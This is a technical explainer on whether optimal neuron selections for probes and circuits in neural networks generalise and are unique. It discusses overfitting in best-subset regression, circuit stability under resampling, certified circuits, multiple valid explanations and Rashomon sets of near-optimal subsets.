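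## Does an optimal selection hold up on new data?

A proof that a probe's neurons are optimal applies only to the examples in the dataset. But a researcher who reports that five neurons detect French usually means that they detect it in other texts too. The best subset on one sample can do worse on new text than a subset that scored slightly lower on the original sample.

### Searching the noise

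Suppose that none of the candidate neurons has anything to do with the property *y*, so that *y* is pure noise around zero. A linear regression on any subset splits *y* into fitted values *ŷ* and leftover errors at right angles to them, so

‖*y*‖² = ‖*ŷ*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖²

The last term is the training error. The correct prediction here is always zero, so ‖*ŷ*‖² measures how wrong the probe's predictions are. The two terms have a fixed sum, so the subset with the lowest training error has the highest prediction error. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) uses this case to show how badly best-subset selection can fail, since with no signal it picks the worst predictor among all least-squares fits of the same size.

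Having more candidates makes overfitting worse. If the neurons' activations are uncorrelated and the noise is normal with variance σ², one neuron chosen in advance reduces the training error by σ² on average, purely by fitting noise. The best of 1,000 such neurons, which an exact solver is certain to find, reduces it by about 12σ².

Most properties that researchers probe for are not pure noise, so the damage depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. A perfect model explains SNR/(1 + SNR) of the variance in *y*, which is 20% at an SNR of 0.25, 50% at 1 and 86% at 6.

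### Best subset against the lasso

In their 2015 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues argued that best-subset selection predicts better than the lasso and uses fewer variables. They used synthetic data, so they knew which variables mattered. One group of tests had 500 samples and 100 variables, ten of which mattered, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 between neighbouring variables. Another had 30 to 50 samples and 1,000 to 2,000 variables. The signal-to-noise ratios ran from about 2 to 10. For each method, they kept the model that predicted best on separate validation data.

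With 500 samples, best-subset selection almost always had the lowest prediction error, and the lasso selected many irrelevant variables. The lasso shrinks every weight, so it leaves part of each relevant variable's effect unexplained and adds correlated variables to make up the difference. Best-subset selection doesn't shrink the weights of the variables it selects. But Bertsimas and colleagues noted that the lasso predicted slightly better in some of the high-dimensional tests when the signal-to-noise ratio was low.

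Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, replied that most of these SNRs were unrealistically high. In their experience, a model of noisy observational data typically explains about 20% of the variance, and 86% is "unheard of". They repeated the simulations at ten SNRs from 0.05 to 6, with three levels of correlation and four patterns of true weights.

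| Setting | Samples | Variables | Variables that matter | SNR above which best subset beats the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10 | 5 | about 1.22 |
| Medium | 500 | 100 | 5 | about 0.42 |
| High-5 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 | often none up to 6 |
| High-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | often none up to 6 |

The two numerical thresholds are for one pattern of weights and a correlation of 0.35. Stronger correlation usually raised the threshold.

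Hastie and colleagues explain the pattern with effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a method's predictions follow the noise in *y*. They equal the expected number of selected variables for the lasso, but can be much greater than *k* for best-subset selection with *k* variables, because the search for the best subset adapts to the noise. When the signal is strong, this flexibility does little harm, and the lasso's shrinkage becomes the bigger source of error.

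Greedy selection predicted about as well as best-subset selection throughout. It had come last in the 2015 tests with 500 samples, but Bertsimas and colleagues had chosen its number of variables with a formula instead of validation data. In the medium setting, greedy selection took less than a second to produce models of every size up to 50, while the exact solver took about two hours.

Hastie and colleagues gave the solver only three minutes for each subset size. It proved about 18 of 50 solutions optimal in the medium setting and fewer than two in the two largest settings. Best-subset selection might have done better there with more time, particularly at high signal-to-noise ratios.

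The comparison also concerns prediction, but interpretability researchers often care more about which neurons are selected. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) reports that exact selection recovers all the true variables from fewer samples than the lasso needs, with almost no false ones. This advantage also depends on the signal. Mazumder and colleagues warn that when noise is high, it may be statistically impossible for any method to identify the right variables.

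### Adding shrinkage

Mazumder, who had co-written the 2015 paper, and his colleagues proposed keeping the limit on the number of variables and adding a penalty on the weights:

minimise ½‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖ subject to at most *k* nonzero weights

where ‖*w*‖ is either the sum of the weights' sizes or the square root of the sum of their squares. The limit controls how many variables the model uses, and λ controls how far it trusts them. The lasso has to do both jobs with one setting.

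Suppose three uncorrelated noise variables, scaled to length 1, have dot products of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0 with *y*. With *k* = 1, best-subset selection picks the third and gives it a weight of 2.0, for a prediction error of 4. The L1 version of the penalty, with λ = 1.5, reduces the weight to 0.5 and the error to 0.25. But the same penalty would shrink a real effect of 10 to 8.5, adding an error of 2.25, so researchers have to tune λ on validation data.

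In simulations with up to 1,000 variables, seven of which mattered, plain best-subset selection predicted poorly at an SNR of 1. The penalised version predicted about as well as the lasso or ridge regression (which has only an L2 penalty), with far fewer variables than either. At higher SNRs, it behaved much like plain best-subset selection. Mazumder and colleagues also tested 2,000 real features from 72 leukemia samples, with an artificial *y* that depended on ten of the features at an SNR of 2. Plain best-subset selection began to overfit at four features. The best penalised model used eight and predicted better than the best lasso model, which used about 30. The leukemia results came from a heuristic search, without proofs of optimality.

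Another remedy is the relaxed lasso. Hastie and colleagues took the variables the lasso selects and blended its weights with unshrunk ones, using validation data to choose the proportions. The relaxed lasso matched or beat every other method in nearly all their tests and ran in a fraction of a second.

The L2 penalty in optimal sparse probing also gives some protection against noise. Overfitting is probably mild for many of the properties that Gurnee and colleagues studied, because there were thousands of examples and a few neurons often predicted the label well. The risk is greater for a rare property with a few dozen positive examples and a whole layer of candidate neurons.

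Shrinkage makes predictions steadier, but it doesn't guarantee that the same neurons will be selected on new data. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that sparsity conflicts with algorithmic stability, which requires a method's output to change little when one training example changes. The lasso is therefore not stable in this sense either.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

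Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) apply this reasoning to circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Patching measures an edge's effect exactly for one pair of prompts, but the effect differs from pair to pair. A claim about a behaviour concerns the average effect over all prompts that call for it, which we can only estimate from a dataset. The circuit is computed from thousands of such estimates.

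In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For the approximate scores from EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error one tenth as large, which is about 5% of the mean for exact scores and 10% or more for EAP. An edge far above the cutoff should stay selected on new prompts, but two edges near the cutoff whose scores differ by 3% can easily switch ranks.

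Méloux and colleagues then reran the whole search on altered data, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
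|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped datasets | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's. A bootstrapped dataset omits about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it holds less information than a new dataset of the same size. This may be one reason the circuits found on bootstrapped datasets varied most.

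The index varied widely between models and tasks. Under bootstrapping, GPT-2 Small always gave the same circuit for subject-verb agreement, while the instruction-tuned Llama had an average index of only 0.33 when completing year ranges with a later year. Some of the Llama circuits were also very small and unfaithful. On indirect object identification, different settings of the method gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the instruction-tuned model on at least 69% of prompts. A low index matters less for such circuits, because replacing two edges out of seven already lowers it to 0.56 and the circuits are too unfaithful to rely on. GPT-2 Small's circuits for the same task are more worrying, because they disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts but still had an average index of 0.67.

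Méloux and colleagues also varied the data and the method's settings together, producing 330 circuits for the year-range task in GPT-2 Small. Of the model's 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 in at least 30% of them. Only four appeared in more than 80%, though the paper also gives this number as seven. The most common edge, from the second-to-last MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

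An exact solver would not remove this variation. It would find the circuit with the highest total score for each resampled dataset and prove each one optimal, even if the circuits differed.

### Voting over subsamples

*Certified Circuits*, published in February 2026, presents a way to certify that individual components survive small changes to the dataset. It works with any circuit-finding method:

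1. Start with a concept dataset, such as 50 images of crocodiles.
2. Delete each example independently with probability *p*, and run the method on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Certify a component as "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of runs, and as "out" if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise abstain.

A statistical test accounts for the limited number of runs, so that all the certified decisions together hold with 99.9% confidence. The final circuit contains only the components certified as in. Components on which the method abstains are left out, with no guarantee about whether they belong.

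The certificate covers edits to the dataset, where one edit adds, removes or replaces one example. In the image experiments, each run deleted each image with probability *p* = 0.6, and the vote threshold τ was 0.95. If someone replaces one image, the 60% of runs that delete it are unaffected, so the replacement can change at most 40% of the votes. A component with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority.

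With *r* edits, a run is unaffected if it deletes all *r* examples, which has probability *p*ʳ. The component keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least 0.5, so the number of edits covered, called the certified radius, is

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

This gives a radius of 1 for the image circuits. Two edits could change 64% of the votes, enough to overturn the decision.

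The proof in *Certified Circuits* covers only the majority decision on components already certified, although the paper describes the whole circuit as provably unchanged within this radius. A component that fell from 96% of the votes to 56% would keep its majority, but the method would abstain on it when rerun on the edited data. A component just below the threshold could likewise rise above it. The reported circuit can therefore change after a single edit.

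For GPT-2 Small, the researchers deleted 95% or 99% of the prompts and obtained radii from 8 to 59. The datasets had 100 prompts, so at 99% deletion a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. The largest radii deserve some caution because an edge must appear in most of these empty runs to appear in 95% of all runs, and the published algorithm has no step for handling empty runs.

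### Accuracy, size and shifted data

The main image experiments used circuits for 100 object classes in ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The uncertified baseline kept the channels with the highest relevance scores in each block. To test a circuit, the researchers set all channels outside it to zero and measured how often the network named the right class. For GPT-2 Small, the baseline was EAP-IG, and accuracy was how often the model predicted the correct next token. The table gives the best accuracy across all circuit sizes and the share of components kept at that size.

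| Test data | Full model accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Certified accuracy | Baseline size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original images | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.336 |
| ImageNet-A, naturally misleading images | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.400 | 0.342 |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.400 | 0.269 |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.700 | 0.416 |
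| Indirect objects, with distractions | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.487 |
| Harder indirect objects, with distractions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.300 | 0.297 |
| Later years, with distractions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

On held-out prompts without the added distractions, both kinds of GPT-2 circuit reached 100%, and the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer edges.

The image results are less impressive than they look. The ImageNet row reuses the images used to find the circuits, and picking the best size on the test data inflates both methods' scores. The researchers also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. The model itself gets only 7% of the ImageNet-A images right, so a circuit that scores 94% on them behaves very differently from the model.

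The gains also depend on the model and the scoring method. For a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two points. When the researchers scored ResNet-101's channels by activation instead of relevance, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 0.80 to 0.82.

Combining many runs could account for part of the benefit. To test this, the researchers built circuits by simple majority vote across the same 1,000 subsamples. These circuits beat the baseline but did much worse than the certified circuits, so requiring near-unanimous votes also helped. The channels excluded from a circuit for digital watches responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches.

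Certification took only 2.4 seconds per image class, compared with 1.0 for a single baseline circuit, because the program computed each image's scores once and reused them for every subsample. Larger radii need more data. With 50 images per class, a radius of 11 or more noticeably reduced accuracy. With 1,000 images, circuits certified at a radius of 59 beat the baseline on all the image sets.

### Stable without being optimal, and the reverse

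A method that selected the first five neurons of a layer regardless of the data would receive a perfect stability certificate, but its probe would probably be useless. A more realistic method could be just as stable and still choose a poor set, for example by always keeping two neurons that carry the same information.

Removing a single example can also change which selection is optimal. Suppose a solver proves that neuron A is the best single neuron for a probe, with a total loss of 500.0 over 10,000 examples, and neuron B comes second with 500.6. One example adds 0.9 to B's loss and nothing to A's. Without that example, B's loss is 499.7 or less. If A's loss stays close to 500.0, the solver will now prove that B is the best, and each proof is valid for the dataset it used.

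Using an exact solver inside the voting procedure would not combine the two guarantees. If two neurons are interchangeable, the solver may pick each in about half the runs. The procedure would then abstain from both, even though every optimal probe contains one of them. The certified set would be stable but worse than any set the solver found.

### Testing and reporting a selection

Researchers who want a selection to generalize need to set test examples aside before doing anything else, including drawing up a shortlist. If they rank neurons on all the data and split it afterwards, the test examples have already influenced the selection, and the test score will tend to be too high. They also need to choose the number of components and the strength of the penalty using validation data separate from the final test. For a circuit, the test should include prompts with new wording, because resampling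 prompts from one template cannot show whether the circuit depends on that template.

Resampling should repeat the whole selection, from the shortlist to the final search. If the shortlist stayed fixed, the resamples would not show how much its membership varies. At 60 seconds per solve, 100 resamples take 100 minutes for one property and one value of *k*. Researchers could reduce this time by using a heuristic or stopping the solver early on the resamples, and requiring a full proof only for the original dataset.

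Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap resamples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task for which they list bootstrap results, only GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement reaches that minimum.

The index treats all components alike, so it helps to also report how often each one appears. Suppose a solver proves that neurons 12 and 40 are the best pair, and that over 100 resamples neuron 12 appears 98 times, neuron 40 appears 55 times and neuron 41 appears 43 times. The case for neuron 12 is strong, but the data barely distinguish neuron 40 from neuron 41, even though the solver proved the pair with neuron 40 optimal.

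## Is the optimal selection the only one?

Suppose that neurons 40 and 41 have identical activations on every example in a dataset. Replacing neuron 40 with neuron 41 in a probe, with the same weight, leaves the loss unchanged. A solver looking for the best single neuron may return neuron 40 and prove that no other choice has a lower loss. The certificate is valid, but the solver's output does not show that neuron 41 is equally good.

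A selection problem has only one optimal value, but any number of subsets can reach it. An optimality gap of zero proves that the solver's subset is optimal but doesn't rule out others that are equally good. Branch and bound tends to hide these ties. For example, if neurons 40 and 41 are interchangeable and the solver first finds an optimal subset with neuron 40, it prunes the branch with neuron 41 because that branch can't lower the loss.

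### Counting every explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, February 2025) looked for every valid explanation of what some very small networks compute. The researchers trained multilayer perceptrons on logic gates such as exclusive-or (XOR). Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of *k* neurons and one output per gate. With *k* = 3 and one gate, a network has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, sets of connections to try. The researchers ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network deleted and called it perfect if it made no mistakes on the validation data.

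A perfect circuit shows where the computation could take place, but not what each neuron contributes. To interpret a circuit, the team assigned a logic gate to each neuron by choosing a boundary and reading activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. The gate can depend on the boundary chosen. If a neuron outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂, its activation is 0, 1 or 2, so a boundary of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a boundary of 1.5 makes it an AND gate.

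One XOR network with *k* = 3 had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they patched those neurons with activations from another input and made the corresponding swap in the algorithm. A match was perfect if the network and the algorithm always gave the same output. In the same network, two candidate algorithms had a combined 159 perfect matches. In another network, the team tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth. Four matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

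Larger networks had far more explanations. As *k* rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

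The way a network was trained had some effect on how many explanations it had. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a lower loss modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms but not the number of circuits.

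A heuristic could have disproved uniqueness by finding two perfect circuits, but only exhaustive search can identify the few networks with a single match or show how the number of explanations changes with network size and training.

Enumeration also limited the study to toy networks. For a less artificial case, the team trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, enumerated the circuits in its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. However, the team had given those last layers only three neurons each to make enumeration possible, so the result is weak evidence about networks of ordinary width.

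### Would the smallest circuit be unique?

Asking for the smallest circuit sometimes removes the ambiguity. In the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, only one component can produce the output alone. But the smallest circuit may not be unique. If a circuit needs eight neurons and each has an identical copy, there are 2⁸, or 256, smallest circuits.

Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Even after a researcher chooses a circuit, it may have more than one interpretation. One of the 12 sparsest circuits in an XOR network had 24.

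### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that explanations only need to be useful. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, a researcher who wants to predict a model's output could use any circuit that predicts it well. But the alternatives matter to a researcher who wants to control the output, because neuron 41 may still produce that output after someone disables neuron 40.

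Researchers could also adopt stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on causal abstraction, a theory that requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. A simple rule of this kind is that the model must fail without the selected components. If either neuron 40 or neuron 41 is enough for the model to detect French, neither neuron passes this rule alone, but the pair does, so the rule removes the ambiguity by making the selection larger. No one has shown that such criteria would leave exactly one explanation in general.

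### Many circuits, one mechanism

A third reply is that circuits that look different can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. The copying rule doesn't depend on the words, so they varied only how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC on four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three datasets for each, and obtained 75 circuits per task.

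The circuits differed considerably, and slightly more between bands than within them. Someone who compared one circuit per band might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. To check, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges helped almost as much on the other conditions, whereas edges that handled one band specially should have helped mainly on that band.

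| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Benefit of band-specific edges elsewhere, as a share of the benefit on their own band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The overlap is the average Jaccard index. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.

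The team also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when a model had them. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. The circuits for copying and for memorised answers had an overlap of just 0.211, and the edges specific to one did not help with the other.

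On a second task, subject-verb agreement, band-specific edges again helped nearly as much on other bands. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically significant advantage, 1.9 percentage points, on the band used to find the circuit.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. But the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. Activations from different bands were almost perfectly interchangeable, but in two of those models the team measured this at the last layer, where the model has already computed the answer. Many of the edges that differ may be superfluous, so the smallest circuits might overlap more or less than these do.

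In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the search method instead of the words and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), using thousands of combinations of settings from published code. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%. Agreement between circuits on which prompts they got right, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

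Many of these circuits had only ten edges and did little better than guessing, which explains part of the disagreement. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. This means a researcher can't use one circuit to predict which prompts another will get wrong. The low kappa doesn't prove that the circuits' mechanisms differ, because two accurate circuits could share a mechanism and still make their few mistakes on different prompts.

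### Excluding a solution already found

An exact solver can search for alternatives directly. If it has already found the subset *S*, a researcher can add the constraint

Σ (1 − *z*ᵢ) over *i* in *S* + Σ *z*ᵢ over *i* not in *S* ≥ 1

and run it again. The left side counts the switches that differ from *S*, so the constraint excludes *S* and nothing else. *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) describes constraints of this kind, which optimisation researchers call no-good cuts. Adding one after each run makes the solver list the subsets from best to worst. *Forbidden vertices* (2013) proves that if a computer can minimise any linear objective over a set of 0-or-1 solutions in polynomial time, it can also list the best solutions in polynomial time.

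In the three-neuron example from the discussion of solvers, the best pair was {*x*₁, *x*₂}. The constraint that excludes it is

(1 − *z*₁) + (1 − *z*₂) + *z*₃ ≥ 1

The solver then returns {*x*₁, *x*₃} or {*x*₂, *x*₃}, which each explain 73.5% of *y*, compared with 100% for {*x*₁, *x*₂}. This proves that {*x*₁, *x*₂} is the only best pair. On a larger problem, the solver could stop as soon as its lower bound rose above the optimal loss, which would prove uniqueness without finding the runner-up.

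The runner-up often differs from the best subset by only one neuron. To find a substantially different subset, a researcher can require at least *d* of the *k* selected neurons to change:

Σ *z*ᵢ over *i* in *S* ≤ *k* − *d*

Setting *d* equal to *k* allows no overlap at all.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a softer version of this idea on GPT-2. They trained a mask to find one circuit, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. On IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, only about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

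After 20 such runs, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues searched all the subsets of these 11 and found a path of three edges that was 86.7% accurate alone. Removing any one of the three from the full model hardly affected its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the team banned all three edges, their search found accurate circuits for each of the two sentence patterns separately, but none for the whole task. This suggests, but does not prove, that an accurate circuit for the whole task needs at least one of the three edges.

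A researcher could also add exclusion constraints to the integer program that Nikankin and colleagues used for circuits, and so list the 100 circuits with the highest total attribution scores. They could then measure the faithfulness of each circuit and keep the most faithful one. No one appears to have tried this.

### The set of near-optimal subsets

Listing subsets one at a time is slow when many of them are nearly tied. Researchers can instead define the whole set of subsets whose loss is close to the optimal loss *L**:

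*R*(ε) = all *S* with |*S*| ≤ *k* and *L*(*S*) ≤ *L** + ε

This is a Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the exact set is generally intractable to compute for whole neural networks, whose weights can vary continuously. For sparse probes, the number of subsets is at least finite.

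Branch and bound can collect the set with a small change to its pruning rule. The solver normally discards a branch when its lower bound reaches the incumbent's loss. To collect the set, it discards a branch only when the bound exceeds *L** + ε, and it saves every qualifying subset. The looser rule leaves more branches to explore. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) presents a solver that can do this for sparse linear and logistic models, among others. It processes many branches at once on a GPU, which made it up to 10 to 100 times faster at finding the optimum than handling them one by one. Liu and Lodi believe it is the first method to collect the whole set for a broad class of models other than sparse decision trees.

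For trees, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the members in order of their objective values, so a user can stop early. Computing the exact set can still take a great deal of memory and time. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximation that takes orders of magnitude less of both and usually recovers almost all of the set.

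A researcher may not need a full list of the near-optimal subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that calculate extreme properties of such a set without listing its members. For a probe, it is probably most useful to know which neurons are in every near-optimal subset and which are in none.

Suppose the best probe has a loss of 0.500 and includes neurons 12 and 40, and the researcher sets ε to 0.005. The solver can then test neurons by forcing their switches on or off, as in safe screening:

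| Restriction | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 12 off | Lower bound of 0.520 | Every near-optimal probe uses neuron 12 |
| Neuron 40 off | Finds a probe with a loss of 0.501 | Neuron 40 is replaceable |
| Neurons 40 and 41 both off | Lower bound of 0.518 | Every near-optimal probe uses neuron 40 or 41 |
| Neuron 7 on | Lower bound of 0.511 | No near-optimal probe uses neuron 7 |

These conclusions are stronger than the claim that neurons 12 and 40 belong to the optimal probe, because they distinguish a neuron found in every near-optimal probe of this size from one that only narrowly beat an alternative. They also show that neuron 7 is in no near-optimal probe. The optimal probe alone could not show this, because a neuron missing from it may appear in another near-optimal probe. Any neuron that all near-optimal probes share must also be in the optimal probe, so at most *k* extra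 solves are needed to find them all.

The answers depend on ε. In the three-neuron example, {*x*₁, *x*₂} has a squared error of 0 and the other two pairs have an error of 0.529. If ε is below 0.529, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are in every near-optimal pair, but if it is larger, all three pairs qualify and no neuron is in all of them. A sensible ε is at least as large as the differences in loss that would come from drawing a new dataset.

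In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in a simulation of a fly's nervous system. A published circuit of 148 neurons was enough to produce walking. At a tolerance of 0.05, they found no other circuit of similar size that worked, but at 0.10 they found several. Their search was heuristic, so even at 0.05 the circuit is known to be unique only among those they tested.

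### Alternatives inside language models

No study appears to have computed a certified near-optimal set for probes or circuits in a language model. For probes, researchers could apply the solver from Liu and Lodi to activations without modification. When the objective is measured faithfulness, there is no lower bound for pruning the search, so researchers have to test every subset.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, where each group has 4,096 subsets. The prompts were two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step, whose answer is Simba, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

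| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons that flip the Lion King answer | Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's original answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. For the other nine questions with the larger lead, any two subsets that worked shared at least one neuron, but a single neuron need not have been in all of them. For example, {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*} overlap in pairs but have no common member.

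These counts cover only the 12 neurons in each group, which Yavuz selected mainly by their individual effects, so the model may still have separate alternatives outside the group.

The counts also depend on the patching method. In another experiment, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets and found many smaller ones that produced at least half of this effect. But replacing the same neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so although the model depended on these neurons, they carried no detectable information about which city was correct.
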